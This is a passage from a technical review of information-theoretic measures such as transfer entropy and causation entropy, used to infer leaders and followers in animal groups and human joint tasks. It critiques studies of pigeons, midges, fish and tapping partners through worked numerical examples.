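A running total of chance results also tends to rise and then fall. The researchers accepted a peak or trough as a change of leader only if the total moved one way for at least two windows and then the other way for at least two. If the direction in each window were random, about 70 per cent of 12-window flights would contain such a reversal. They also set a threshold from partner-swapped surrogates and ignored reversals near the start or end of a flight, which should have removed some false changes. They compared the proposed changes with the birds' movements and with video, and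 found sharp turns at those times. But a bird can turn sharply without a change of leader, and nobody knew independently who was leading.

Coarser coding would allow shorter windows. With only two states per animal and a history length of one, 25 observations have an expected bias of about 0.06 bits, which is small compared with the walkers' 0.42 bits. But coarser coding no longer allows short windows if the analysis needs a long history. A one-minute window from a pigeon flight has only 300 samples for the 1,024 possible histories that Valentini and colleagues used, and the birds changed places much more often than once a minute.

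Other researchers avoid fixed windows by building the analysis around events. *Body orientation change of neighbors leads to scale-free correlation in collective motion* describes a separate network of leaders and followers for each collective U-turn, based on lagged correlation between the start and end of the turn. Sridhar and colleagues looked for the moments when an animal switches from following one neighbour to another. They found that animals tend to follow neighbours that are close and relatively far forward. For simplicity, they assumed that an animal follows at most one neighbour at a time.

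Local transfer entropy estimates probabilities from the whole recording, so it needs less data for each moment than windows do. But the analyst has to assume that the same rules of response apply throughout. This is reasonable if two pigeons change places but always respond to whichever bird is in front, and less reasonable if one bird stops responding to the other altogether, as the walkers did when they exchanged roles.

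## Moving from pairs to groups: indirect influence and common causes

Pairwise comparisons, like those in the study of fish U-turns, leave out the rest of the group. Third parties can make one individual appear to influence another directly when it influences the other only through an intermediary, or not at all.

### Chains and common causes

The first error arises in a chain, such as the earlier example with a third walker added. The third walker copies the second's previous direction nine times in ten, just as the second copies the first. With a history length of one step, transfer entropy from the second walker to the third is 0.49 bits, but transfer entropy from the first to the third is also 0.09 bits, even though the third pays no attention to the first. The first walker seldom switches direction, so its current direction usually matches the second walker's current direction, which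 the third is likely to copy next.

The 0.09 bits reflect a real influence, because turning the first walker around would usually turn the third one two steps later. But that influence passes through the second walker and would stop if the second walker left, so it would be wrong to conclude that the third walker is watching the first.

The second error comes from a common cause, and here the apparent leader may have no influence at all. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, Z, at every step, out of the camera's view. Individual A repeats each result after one step, and individual B repeats it after two. A and B ignore each other. B's own past says nothing about its next move, because the tosses are independent, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. But B's next move is always the same as A's present one, so knowing A's state removes all the uncertainty:

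T(A→B) = H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ) − H(Bₙ₊₁ | Bₙ, Aₙ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit

Transfer entropy from A to B is the highest possible for a behaviour with two states, and transfer entropy from B to A is zero. Forcing A to do something else would not change B's behaviour, even though A is a perfect leader by the usual reading of these values.

An analyst who had recorded the coin could correct the error, but only by including the right toss:

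| What the analyst includes besides B's own past | Transfer entropy from A to B |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit |
| The present toss, Zₙ | 1 bit |
| The previous toss, Zₙ₋₁ | 0 bits |

B's next move repeats the previous toss, so the present toss doesn't help predict it. An analyst would therefore still name A as the leader even after including the coin, the true cause, with a history length of one.

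### Conditional transfer entropy and causation entropy

Conditional transfer entropy makes this correction. With W as the third party, the formula is:

T(X→Y | W) = H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ, Wₙ) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Yₙ, Wₙ, Xₙ)

In the chain of walkers, including the second walker's last direction reduces the transfer entropy from the first to the third from 0.09 bits to exactly zero.

Sun and Bollt (2015), in *Causation Entropy Identifies Indirect Influences, Dominance of Neighbors and Anticipatory Couplings*, defined a more general measure. Causation entropy is the reduction in uncertainty about the target from knowing the source, given any chosen set of individuals, S:

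C(X→Y | S) = H(Yₙ₊₁ | Sₙ) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Sₙ, Xₙ)

If S is empty, this is lagged mutual information. If S contains only the target, it is transfer entropy, and if S contains the target and others, it is conditional transfer entropy. Including the target's own past is therefore optional, which is useful when other individuals' pasts predict the target better than its own past does.

Sun and Bollt tested causation entropy on small networks of simulated oscillators. In a chain of three, transfer entropy from the first to the last was positive, but causation entropy, which also conditioned on the middle oscillator, was close to zero. In another network, transfer entropy was positive from an oscillator that had no influence on the target, even indirectly. A neighbour almost completely determined the target's next state, so the target's present state was little help in predicting it. The target's earlier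 state did help, and the uninvolved oscillator carried information about that earlier state because it had responded to it. Conditioning on the neighbour as well again brought the value close to zero.

*Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* points out that causation entropy measures prediction, despite its name. It can also miss a real leader. Suppose B copied A instead of the coin. The recording would be the same, so no calculation on it could distinguish the two cases. Including the previous toss would again reduce the transfer entropy from A to B to zero, even though A now leads B.

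They can be told apart if A sometimes makes mistakes. If A miscopies one toss in ten, conditional transfer entropy from A to B is 0.47 bits when B copies A, because B repeats the mistakes, and zero when B copies the coin. Conditioning can therefore separate a leader from a common cause only if the leader's behaviour varies in ways the common cause does not explain.

### Why each added individual needs more data

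Conditioning on everyone else in the group soon requires an impractical amount of data. If each animal has 8 possible states, a pair has 512 combinations of the source's state, the target's state and the target's next state. A third animal raises this to 4,096 and a fourth to 32,768. With each added animal, the recording must be eight times as long to keep the same average number of observations per combination.

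Even two states per animal are too many when conditioning on the rest of a moderately large group. With 1,000 samples, the expected bias is about 0.0014 bits for an isolated pair, but roughly 0.37 bits for a pair in a group of ten, conditioned on the other eight. Reducing the bias to 0.0014 bits in the larger group would take 256,000 samples.

Longer histories add to the problem. *Quantifying Causal Coupling Strength* (2012) gives the number of values the analyst must consider together as the number of individuals times the number of past steps, plus one. Five fish with three past states each require 16 values, which have 65,536 possible combinations even if each value can only be clockwise or counterclockwise. *Characterizing Multivariate Information Flows* (2012) reports that, with an unoptimised program, calculations with more than five variables required a great deal of computation.

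A compromise is to condition only on the most relevant individuals. *Shortcomings of transfer entropy and partial transfer entropy* (2020) compared several methods for choosing a few variables to condition on. As the number of variables grew, these methods did better than both ordinary transfer entropy and conditioning on every variable.

Causation entropy has its own search procedure, in which the analyst first adds the individual that best predicts the target, then the one that most improves that prediction, until no one left improves it significantly. The analyst then removes anyone whose contribution the others in the set already cover. In a chain, for example, the first animal may be added early and later removed because the middle one covers its contribution. Sun, Taylor and Bollt (2014) proved in *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* that a target's direct sources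 are the smallest set that maximises causation entropy. Their proof covers processes whose rules do not change and whose next state depends only on the present one. *CausationEntropy* (2026) describes an open-source version of the search and reports that software for it was hard to obtain until recently.

### Who responds to whom in a swarm of midges

*Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior* (Lord, Sun and colleagues, 2016) applied this search to mating swarms of the midge *Chironomus riparius*. The swarms have little visible order, so an observer can't easily tell which midges are interacting. Three cameras recorded 126 swarming events at 100 frames a second, and the researchers calculated each midge's acceleration in three dimensions. They analysed periods in which the same number of midges, at least five, stayed in view. They split these into one-second windows,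 assumed a response time of 0.05 seconds and always included the target's own state.

After the search, each midge had on average two or three "causal neighbours", meaning others that still helped to predict its acceleration. This number did not seem to depend on swarm size. The links also changed quickly. In one swarm of five, the other four all responded to midge 4 in the first window, but about a third of a second later midge 1 had the most followers. The most-followed midge was not at the centre of the swarm in either window. Lord and colleagues suggest that a midge pays attention to a roughly constant number of others at a time, perhaps to identify their sex.

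The shortage of data could also explain the constant number. Each acceleration has three components, so testing one source involves three values each for the source, the target's present state and its next state, or nine in total. Every neighbour already in the set adds three more. Once the set contains two neighbours, testing a third means finding similar moments in 15 dimensions with only 100 samples. The search would probably stop there even if the midge were responding to ten others.

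Some of the links may also be false. Lord and colleagues tested each link at the 1 per cent level, but the search picks the best of many candidates. If 30 midges ignored each other and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one of a midge's 29 candidates would pass is about one in four. The researchers acknowledge that the error rate of the whole search is higher than 1 per cent. They also made their surrogates by shuffling time steps, which gives too low a baseline for smooth movement. They cite the links' persistence across overlapping windows as evidence of reliability, but these windows share most of their samples, so a chance link would persist too.

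The study's main finding is that a midge's nearest causal neighbour is often not the midge closest to it. False links would produce the same pattern, because they would tend to connect midges at random distances. To check this, Lord and colleagues replaced 10 or 20 per cent of nearest neighbours with randomly chosen midges. The causal neighbours were still further away than these replacements would explain. The finding therefore holds if no more than about a fifth of the links are false, but nobody knows the real proportion.

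Even a perfect search would find influence rather than leadership. In the simulated chain described by Garland and colleagues, every animal swerves to avoid every other, so causation entropy would link them all, as transfer entropy would.

### Finding one leader without mapping every link

A researcher who only wants to know which animal leads the group may not need to remove every false link. Two followers of the same leader may seem to influence each other, but the leader should still have the highest average net transfer entropy to all the others. Mwaffo, Butail and Porfiri (2017), in *Analysis of Pairwise Interactions in a Maximum Likelihood Sense to Identify Leaders*, gave each animal a score based on this average. They calculated similar scores from lagged correlation and from the timing of sudden turns, then combined the three.

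They tested the scores on 100 simulations of five fish in a round tank, in which one fish ignored the rest. They measured accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen leader scores higher than a randomly chosen follower, which is 0.5 for guessing. Lagged correlation reached 0.67. Of transfer entropy and event timing, one reached 0.85 and the other 0.90, but the paper's text and a figure caption differ on which. The combination reached 0.99.

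That figure is for the best possible combination, which was too complicated to use in practice. The simpler rule that Mwaffo and colleagues applied to real fish identified 76 per cent of the simulated leaders and wrongly flagged 8 per cent of the followers as leaders. Because each group had four followers for every leader, about 30 per cent of the fish it flagged would be followers. The researchers also chose the rule because it performed well on these same simulations.

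Mwaffo and colleagues then used the rule on ten groups of five live zebrafish, after giving caffeine to one fish in each group. The rule classified the treated fish as a leader in all ten groups. They compared this result with a one-in-five chance, which assumes that the rule selects exactly one leader per group, but it can select several or none.

It is also unclear whether the other fish really followed the treated fish. If the rule identified real leaders only 76 per cent of the time, as in the simulations, it would find all ten in 6 per cent of such experiments. It may have worked better on live fish, or it may have responded to something else that caffeine changed. The researchers suggest that caffeine may cause more fast, sudden turns. Transfer entropy and event timing both use changes in movement, so a fish that turns more gives them more information than a leader that swims steadily.

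The best clue to a leader may be how little it responds to others. Sun, Rossi and colleagues (2014), in *Information Transfer in Swarms with Leaders*, simulated a swarm in which 15 per cent of individuals had a preferred direction but otherwise behaved much like the rest. These leaders were hard to pick out by eye, and were best distinguished by receiving less transfer entropy than followers. However, the researchers estimated the probabilities separately for leaders and followers, so they had to know in advance who the leaders were, which a field researcher would not. Also, an animal that ignores the group may be a loner that nobody follows.

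### Lagged mutual information as a cheaper measure

*Probing Asymmetric Interactions with Time-Separated Mutual Information* proposes going back to lagged mutual information because it needs less data. The researchers argue that transfer entropy is hard to estimate from typical animal recordings, and that causation entropy is harder still. They instead calculate lagged mutual information at many delays and look for a peak. In their model, the follower moves to where the leader was a fixed time earlier, with some error. They show that lagged mutual information must then peak at that delay and decline on either side.

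They tested this on pairs of golden shiners swimming in a ring-shaped tank for 30 minutes. In the recording they analysed, one fish was in front most of the time, and lagged mutual information peaked when that fish's position was taken about 0.53 seconds earlier than the other's. There was no peak in the other direction.

The argument about data is sound. A 30-minute recording at 40 frames a second has 72,000 frames, but successive frames are nearly identical. If samples have to be 2.5 seconds apart to be roughly independent, as in the researchers' simulations, the recording provides only 720. With eight states per fish, the expected bias would be about 0.05 bits for lagged mutual information and 0.39 bits for transfer entropy.

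The case for treating a peak as a sign of leadership is weaker. In the coin example, lagged mutual information from A to B is 1 bit at a delay of one step and zero at every other delay. The peak is as sharp as possible, yet A has no influence on B. Transfer entropy is equally misleading here. The researchers accept that a peak is consistent with leadership but does not prove it. *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion* (2020) likewise concludes that both measures can mislead about who influences whom.

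The experiment provides little evidence about how often the method works. The researchers say they chose the recording in which one fish most clearly seemed to follow the other, because they wanted an ideal case for trying out the method. They had no independent evidence of which fish was leading. They also interpret the delay as a reaction time, but a fish that could react faster and chose to stay half a second behind would fit their model equally well.

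For a short recording, lagged mutual information is a reasonable first check of which of two animals tends to move first, but it does not control for the follower's own past.

### What group averages show about individuals

Another way to get more from limited data is to average over many pairs. Ward, Schaerf and colleagues (2018) did this in *Cohesion, order and information flow in the collective motion of mixed-species shoals*. They filmed fish in a ring-shaped tank, using six shoals of three threespine sticklebacks and three roach, and six shoals of three threespine and three ninespine sticklebacks.

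In the shoals with roach, threespine sticklebacks were the stronger sources (p = 0.007) and also swam nearer the front. In the shoals with both stickleback species, the ninespines were the stronger sources, although the two species did not differ significantly in position. An observer who judged leadership by position alone would have missed this second difference.

The averages cannot show whether all three fish of a species were influential or only one. If one stickleback had a transfer entropy of 0.09 bits to each roach and the other two had none, the average would be 0.03 bits, the same as if all three had 0.03. The calculation also compared fish two at a time, so its results include influence that passed through other fish. Ward and colleagues warn that two fish could be responding independently to an external cue. If sticklebacks usually swim in front, they reach each part of the tank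 first, which could make them look like sources of influence.

Kent, Lukeman and colleagues (2019) averaged even more broadly in *Speed-mediated properties of schooling*. They filmed groups of five rainbowfish and, for each stretch of swimming, averaged transfer entropy over all 20 ordered pairs. The average was higher when the fish swam fast, and also when they were well aligned. Kent and colleagues infer that fast, aligned groups coordinate better.

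This average cannot show who leads. It includes both directions for every pair, so swapping every leader and follower would not change it. A school with one strong leader could also have the same average as a school in which all five fish respond to each other weakly. To find a leader, a researcher would have to keep the 20 values separate and check whether the same fish remained the strongest source from one stretch of swimming to the next.

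## Why the measure can name the wrong leader in a pair

Transfer entropy can give the wrong answer even when only two individuals are present and nothing else affects them. The walker examples below use exact probabilities, so more data would not remove their errors. Some errors make a follower appear to influence its leader, though the leader still appears to have more influence, while others make the follower look like the leader.

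### A leader with a longer memory

Suppose a leader repeats the direction it took two steps earlier with probability 0.9, and a follower copies the leader's previous direction with probability 0.9. With a history length of one, the analyst predicts the leader's next direction from its present one, which doesn't help because the leader's choice depends on the step before. The follower has usually just copied that earlier step, so its present direction matches the leader's next direction 82 per cent of the time. Transfer entropy from follower to leader is therefore 0.32 bits, even though the leader ignores the follower.

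Transfer entropy is 0.53 bits from leader to follower and a false 0.32 bits from follower to leader. The net value still identifies the right leader, but the two walkers seem to influence each other. With a history length of two, the leader's own past includes the step the follower copied, and the false value falls to exactly zero.

In *Modes of Information Flow in Collective Cohesion*, Sattari and colleagues found false transfer of this kind between two simulated particles, a follower that adjusted its heading to the leader's and a leader that ignored the follower. They sorted headings into six bins, used a history length of one, and ran the model for 2 million steps from each of 20 starting arrangements. Transfer from follower to leader was negligible when the leader chose a random heading at every step, but clearly positive when the leader tended to keep its heading.

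The role of memory is clearest in a further version, where the leader kept its heading on even-numbered steps and chose a random one on odd-numbered steps. The follower's heading roughly matched the leader's heading one step earlier. Comparing the two particles' headings therefore helped to show whether the leader had just kept or changed its heading, and so which it would do next. Two past steps of the leader would have allowed the same comparison.

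Sattari and colleagues also blame the leader's unrecorded history for the false transfer in the versions where the leader always tended to keep its heading. But in those versions the leader's next heading depends only on its present one, so a history length of one would be enough if the headings were recorded exactly. The 60-degree bins are a more likely cause, because the follower's heading helps to show where within a bin the leader's heading lies.

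An analyst can check for both problems by lengthening the target's history and using finer bins. If the measured transfer shrinks towards zero as the target's past is recorded more fully, it was probably false. Both changes require more data, however.

### Errors in recording the leader

Tracking errors have a similar effect. If a camera misrecords the leader's direction on 20 per cent of steps in the original two-walker example, transfer entropy from leader to follower falls from 0.42 bits to 0.12, because the recording is now a poorer guide to what the follower copied. Transfer entropy from follower to leader rises from zero to 0.01 bits, because the follower's direction is now a better record of the leader's previous direction than the camera's recording is. The follower matches that direction 90 per cent of the time, while the camera records it correctly only 80 per cent of the time.

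A longer history doesn't solve this. Including two past steps from the faulty recording lowers the false value only from 0.010 to 0.006 bits.

The analyst would still identify the right leader here, but the same error rate can produce the wrong answer in another pair. Suppose the leader keeps its direction 95 per cent of the time and the follower copies it perfectly. If 20 per cent of the leader's directions are misrecorded, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits from leader to follower and 0.11 bits from follower to leader. The leader rarely changes direction, so its past adds little to a prediction of what the follower will do next. The follower's perfect copy helps to correct the camera's mistakes about the leader, which makes the leader's next recorded direction easier to predict. Using two past steps lowers the follower-to-leader value to 0.07 bits, but it is still the larger one.

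Tracking errors matter most when one individual is tracked better than the other, perhaps because it is nearer the camera. Researchers can check their effect by measuring the error rate, adding the same errors to a simulated pair with one-way influence, and seeing how much reverse transfer results. *Spurious causalities due to low temporal resolution* (2012) reports that a low sampling rate alone can also make one-way influence look mutual.

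### Followers who anticipate

A follower that predicts its leader can act first, so transfer entropy can identify it as the leader. Suppose someone repeats the choices A, A, B, B, and an observer who has learned the pattern announces each choice one step ahead. The announcements have no effect on the choices. With a history length of one, the person's last choice doesn't help predict the next, since A and B are equally likely to follow it. The announcement reveals the next choice, so transfer entropy from observer to person is 1 bit. With a history length of two, the person's last two choices are enough to predict the next, so transfer entropy from observer to person is zero.

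At the shorter length, transfer entropy from person to observer is also 1 bit, so the net value is zero and the two appear to influence each other equally. At the longer length, transfer entropy from person to observer is also zero, because the announcements are then just as predictable from their own past.

The measured direction reverses completely if the observer can see something the recording leaves out. Suppose the person now chooses at random but shifts their weight one step before each choice, and the observer announces the choice on seeing the shift. If the analyst records only choices and announcements, transfer entropy is 1 bit from observer to person and zero from person to observer, whatever the history length. The recording would be the same if the observer were giving orders and the person were following them, so no calculation on it could distinguish the two cases. The analyst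 would have to record the weight shift, or stop the observer from speaking and see whether the choices change.

In *Prediction or cause?* (2011), Daniel Hahs and Shawn Pethel found the same reversal in simulations. They linked two chaotic systems so that x affected y but y could not affect x, and designed y to predict x to some degree. Under many conditions, transfer entropy identified y as the cause. Pethel described the result in some cases as "the exact wrong answer". The bias grew with the amount of anticipation.

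Coarse recording explains much of this. A typical chaotic rule is xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). Anyone who knew x exactly could calculate its next value, so y could not improve the prediction. But small differences in x grow quickly under this rule. Starting values of 0.10 and 0.12 become 0.29 and 0.09 after three steps. If the analyst puts both starting values in the same bin, the next few values of x are uncertain, and y helps predict them because the simulation calculates y from the exact x.

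Sun and Bollt used the same rule to show that even the timing of an anticipated influence is hard to recover. Their simulation calculated y's next value from the present values of x and y. Transfer entropy to y was positive and similar from both the present x and the next x, as if each had a separate influence. Causation entropy showed that the present x added nothing to the prediction of y's next value once the analyst knew y's present value and the next x. Yet the equation for y used the present x. The present x was redundant for prediction only because x's own rule calculated the next x from it.

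### Possible anticipation in zebrafish

In *Detection of Anticipatory Dynamics between a Pair of Zebrafish*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2023) looked for anticipation in live animals. They put pairs of zebrafish in a tank with two parallel channels, separated by an opaque wall with a door. The fish usually stayed together, and when one went through the door the other soon followed. The researchers treated the fish that tended to go through first as the leader. They then used lagged mutual information to find which fish's movements along the channel were ahead of the other's.

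In 12 of 16 recordings, the fish that led through the door was also ahead along the channel. In the other four, the fish that followed through the door was ahead along the channel, by half a second in one case. Granger causality identified that fish as the source in all four. Transfer entropy from the door leader to the follower was either smaller than in the opposite direction or very close to it.

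Chen and colleagues suggest this may have happened because the fish that followed through the door was predicting where its leader would swim. Another explanation is that one fish chose the channel while the other had more influence over movement within it, much as one ant sets the direction of a tandem run and the other controls the pauses. In that case, the transfer entropy result may have been correct for the behaviour it measured. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether the first fish through the door was in control or whether the roles stayed the same throughout a recording. All four pairs also showed ordinary following in another recording.

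The transfer entropy values are weak evidence in any case, because the recordings were too short to estimate them reliably. The researchers judged that they needed at least five past steps for each fish. With four possible positions per fish, there are about 4.2 million combinations of the two fish's past positions and the next state, but each recording had only about 15,000 frames.

They also simulated a responder that ran ahead of its driver. Granger causality again identified the responder as the leader. It uses unbinned values, so coarse bins cannot fully explain the error. The transfer entropy result is unclear because the paper's text and a figure caption contradict each other about which direction was larger. A referee suggested that the resolution was too coarse. When the researchers made it finer, the direction with the larger transfer entropy switched at some history lengths, but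 the switch disappeared in longer simulations.

### Unlike individuals who influence each other

Net transfer entropy can also point the wrong way when two individuals influence each other but differ in how they move. Suppose A and B are the turning rates of two animals, and that

Aₙ₊₁ = 0.2 Bₙ + random variation

Bₙ₊₁ = 0.9 Bₙ + 0.3 Aₙ + random variation

A and B have equally large random variation. If A turns one unit faster, B turns 0.3 units faster at the next step, while the same change in B makes A turn only 0.2 units faster. A therefore has the stronger influence per unit, but with a history length of one, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits from A to B and 0.22 bits from B to A.

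The difference comes from B's memory. B keeps nine-tenths of its turning rate from one step to the next, so its turns build up and its rate varies far more than A's. These large swings noticeably affect A, even though A responds weakly to each unit of B's turning rate. The net value can reasonably be read as showing that B accounts for more of A's movement than A does of B's, but not as showing which animal responds more strongly to the other.

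Das and Porfiri (2023), in *A controlled transfer entropy approach to detect asymmetric interactions in heterogeneous systems*, showed that net transfer entropy can point to the wrong dominant influence in such pairs. They proposed two alternatives, controlled and fully controlled transfer entropy, which account for more of the individuals' histories. They reported that both consistently gave the correct direction.

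In the example, if the analyst counts only the part of each animal's latest turn that the two animals' earlier turns did not predict, the values become 0.06 bits from A to B and 0.03 bits from B to A, which correctly identify A as the leader. This calculation could still name the wrong leader if one animal moved much more randomly than the other, because a more random source has more new information to pass on.

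The problem can affect most real pairs, because the two animals usually differ, influence each other, or both. The zebrafish simulations that tested net transfer entropy gave both fish the same rules, except that the leader did not respond to the other fish.

### Leaders that leave no trace

A leader that never changes course, like the walker that always goes left, scores zero. A leader also scores zero if the follower copies every move perfectly before the next video frame, because the two recordings are then identical and the leader's past adds nothing to what the follower's own past predicts about its next move. If the follower copies the leader within the same frame nine times in ten, transfer entropy is 0.06 bits, compared with 0.42 bits when it copies one step later.

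James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2018), in *Modes of Information Flow*, simulated this with two chaotic systems, one driving the other. Once the coupling strength passed about 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, the two systems produced identical sequences of recorded states, and transfer entropy fell to zero even though the driver now fully controlled the other system.

Transfer entropy can also fall before the leader's control is complete. *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics* (De Lellis, Ruiz Marín and Porfiri, 2022) models a leader that reverses its direction on 95 per cent of steps. At each step, the follower either copies the leader's last direction or acts independently, usually keeping its own direction. The paper's formulas give a transfer entropy of about 0.35 bits when the follower copies on 85 per cent of steps, but only 0.29 bits when it always copies. A follower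 that always copies alternates as regularly as the leader, so its own past predicts most of its moves.

Very weak influence is also hard to detect, because transfer entropy shrinks faster than the influence does. *Simple physical systems as a reference for multivariate information dynamics* (2025) finds that transfer entropy between weakly interacting random walkers has no term proportional to the interaction strength. Halving a weak influence therefore cuts transfer entropy by roughly three-quarters or more, and it soon becomes too small to distinguish from chance.

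Sampling faster can reveal a follower's delay if there is one, but it doesn't help when the leader never changes course. In that case, the researcher has to intervene and change the leader's behaviour. The measure of causal effect that Lizier and Prokopenko adopted from Ay and Polani relies on such interventions.

### Joint information and the word "flow"

James and colleagues raise a more basic objection about what transfer entropy means, even when it is calculated correctly. Their example uses two strings of zeros and ones, X and Y. Y's next value is 1 only if X and Y currently differ (the "exclusive or" rule), so the 1 bit of transfer entropy from X to Y depends on knowing both pasts.

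An analyst who considers the pasts of X and Y one at a time will credit the whole bit to whichever is added second. James and colleagues reject transfer entropy as a measure of information flow for this reason. They trace the error to the assumption that conditioning on the target's past only removes information. Conditioning does remove the information that the source and target share, but it can also add information that appears only when the two are combined.

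*Modes of Information Flow* separates information flow into three parts. Intrinsic information comes from the source alone, shared information is available from either individual's past, and synergistic information is available only from both pasts together. Lagged mutual information is the sum of the intrinsic and shared parts, while transfer entropy is the sum of the intrinsic and synergistic parts.

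| What the target does next | Lagged mutual information (bits) | Transfer entropy (bits) | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a source that moves at random | 1 | 1 | Intrinsic |
| Alternates in step with the source | 1 | 0 | Shared |
| Follows the exclusive-or rule | 0 | 1 | Synergistic |

To measure the intrinsic part, James and colleagues borrow an idea from cryptography. They ask how much the source's present state and the target's next state could agree on in secret, if an eavesdropper knew the target's present state. That amount is hard to calculate, so they use an upper limit called intrinsic mutual information:

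I(X→Y) = min [ H(Yₙ₊₁ | Ȳₙ) − H(Yₙ₊₁ | Ȳₙ, Xₙ) ]

Here the minimum is over all altered versions Ȳₙ of the target's present state that can be made by merging or scrambling its values without using any other information. Leaving the state unaltered gives transfer entropy, and erasing it gives lagged mutual information, so the intrinsic value can't exceed either. In the original two-walker example, the leader's 0.42 bits are all intrinsic, and the extra 0.11 bits in lagged mutual information are shared.

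The objection is right about information flow, but it weakens claims about leadership less. Under the exclusive-or rule, Y reverses its state whenever X is 1 and keeps it whenever X is 0. If Y were an animal's direction and X a signal from its partner, the partner would decide every turn. Changing the signal would change what the animal did next, which is influence in the ordinary sense. Transfer entropy correctly identifies the partner as the leader, whereas lagged mutual information and intrinsic mutual information are both zero.

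### Testing the proposed replacement

Sattari and colleagues expected that separating the three parts would identify leaders at least as well as transfer entropy, but left this for later work. De Lellis and colleagues tested intrinsic mutual information on their own model, where a history length of one captures all the information the leader's past provides. They simulated 1,000 pairs at each of several strengths of influence, running each pair for 2,000 steps. All the measures detected the leader's influence on the follower in every pair. But intrinsic mutual information also found a false influence from follower to leader in about 48 per cent of pairs, compared with 5 per cent for transfer entropy and 100 per cent for lagged mutual information.

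The false results come from the thresholds. To set them, De Lellis and colleagues simulated pairs with no influence in either direction and took the value that only 5 per cent of those pairs exceeded. This was 0.0023 bits for transfer entropy and 0.00016 bits for intrinsic mutual information. In practice, intrinsic mutual information nearly always equals the smaller of transfer entropy and lagged mutual information. Without any influence, lagged mutual information is tiny, so the threshold for intrinsic mutual information is tiny too. In a real leader–follower pair, shared history makes lagged mutual information much larger, so the intrinsic value from follower to leader is usually the transfer entropy that arises by chance, which often exceeds 0.00016 bits.

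Simulated particles like those of Sattari and colleagues gave similar results when the bins were coarse. With strong influence, the false-positive rate for intrinsic mutual information was 56 per cent with two bins and 14 per cent with three, compared with 1 and 2 per cent for transfer entropy. With four bins, neither measure gave a false positive. When the influence was weak, intrinsic mutual information missed it in 30 to 52 per cent of runs, and transfer entropy missed it in 19 to 26 per cent. Intrinsic mutual information did better in one comparison, with weak influence and three bins, where its false-positive rate was 3 per cent and that of transfer entropy was 8 per cent.

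The 5 per cent error rate for transfer entropy in the first model is the rate that the threshold allows. De Lellis and colleagues recorded the leader exactly and used a sufficient history, which rules out the memory and recording errors described above. With field data, the rate could be much higher.

In a version of *Modes of Information Flow* dated October 2026, James and colleagues accept the problem and recommend a compromise, which is to use transfer entropy to test whether there is any flow and intrinsic mutual information to measure its strength. This can still mislead researchers about leadership, because a partner that decided every turn by the exclusive-or rule would pass the test and then receive a strength of zero.

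## Leaders and followers in human joint tasks

To check who led in a human task, researchers can assign one person to lead or ask both partners afterwards, which they can't do with fish or bats. But in human tasks too, "leader" can mean the person who moves first or the one who has more information. It can also mean the one who puts in more effort, as *Partner-sourced haptic feedback rather than environmental inputs drives coordination improvement* (2025) notes. Some transfer entropy studies define the leader as the person with the higher transfer entropy to the other. Without separate evidence of who led, researchers using this definition can't tell when the measure identifies the wrong person.

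### Tapping in turn

Takamizawa and Kawasaki (2019) used this definition in *Transfer entropy for synchronized behavior estimation of interpersonal relationships in human communication*. They asked 24 young men to take turns with a partner tapping a key for five minutes, with a piano note sounding at each tap. Each man had to match his partner's interval between taps, and nobody set a tempo. Each had two partners, making 24 pairs, and each pair did four sessions. The paper reports these 96 sessions as 96 pairs.

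To get a continuous series, the researchers treated the time between a person's successive taps as one full cycle and recorded the person's phase, or position in that cycle. They dropped the first ten taps and estimated transfer entropy with a kernel estimator, setting the lag to the average interval between taps (1.15 seconds across participants). For a baseline, they shuffled the intervals and recalculated transfer entropy. If it differed significantly between the two directions, they called the person with the higher outgoing transfer entropy the leader. They found a leader in 61 of the 96 sessions.

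They had first tested the method on simulated tappers with known roles. Each program mixed random intervals of about one second with copies of its partner's previous interval. The more random program responded less to its partner, so it counted as the leader. These are the results for the kernel radius they later used for people:

| Share of randomness in the two programs | Higher transfer from the more random program | Significantly higher |
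|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 100% of runs | 80% of runs |
| 80% and 40% | 96% | 38% |
| 60% and 20% | 100% | 35% |
| 60% and 40% | 85% | 19% |
| 40% and 20% | 84% | 11% |
| 80% and 60% | 74% | 11% |

In one way this is a harder test than the zebrafish simulations, because the two programs respond to each other. At this radius, no significant result identified the wrong program as leader. With larger radii, the analysis found more leaders but identified the wrong one in up to 2 per cent of runs. It also found leaders where there were none. With double the radius, it found a significant "leader" in 44 per cent of runs between two programs that were both 80 per cent random.

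However, the simulated leader was always both less responsive and more irregular than the follower, and its irregularity would have raised its score. A person who leads by keeping a steady beat could easily score too low, as could an experienced pigeon that flies steadily. Takamizawa and Kawasaki suggest that the human leaders tapped at their own pace and may have tended towards repetitive behaviour.

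The method also found leaders more often in people than in any simulated pairs except the most unequal. This may be because the men were very unequal, but it may also be because a person's tempo can drift over five minutes, unlike the programs' random intervals. Shuffling the intervals removes any drift, so the baseline may have been too low for people. Another weakness is that a person's phase between two taps depends on when the second tap comes, so the "past" in the calculation already contains some information about the future.

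The men's questionnaires offer some outside evidence. Leaders scored higher than followers on a measure of interest in rules and systems (p < 0.01), though not on measures of empathy or autistic traits. But each man took part in eight sessions, so a few high scorers who often led could have produced this difference. About 75 per cent of followers said they regretted losing the shared rhythm and were happy when they had it, while about 40 per cent of leaders said they did not feel this way. This fits the idea that leaders paid less attention to their partners. However, the paper reports no significant difference on two questions that were more directly about who led: whether the men tried to keep pace with their partner, and whether they concentrated on their own rhythm. It also doesn't report whether the same man led in all four of a pair's sessions, which would have been a useful check.

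### Tilting a shared tablet

In *Tilting Together*, Trendafilov, Schmitz and colleagues (2020) chose a task that neither partner could do alone. Two people sat at right angles and tilted a shared tablet with one finger each, so that each controlled one axis. They had to move a simulated ball clockwise along a target line. In the first experiment, 50 pairs followed a circle for 15 one-minute trials. In the second, 24 pairs followed a slowly rotating ellipse for 30 trials and swapped seats after every five.

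The tablet's gyroscope recorded rotation speed on each axis 60 times a second. The researchers applied the KSG estimator to about 3,000 samples per trial and compared the results with 1,000 random pairings of players. For all pairs together, transfer entropy was significantly above this baseline in every trial of the first experiment and in 26 of the 30 trials of the second. This shows that partners' movements were linked but doesn't identify who led.

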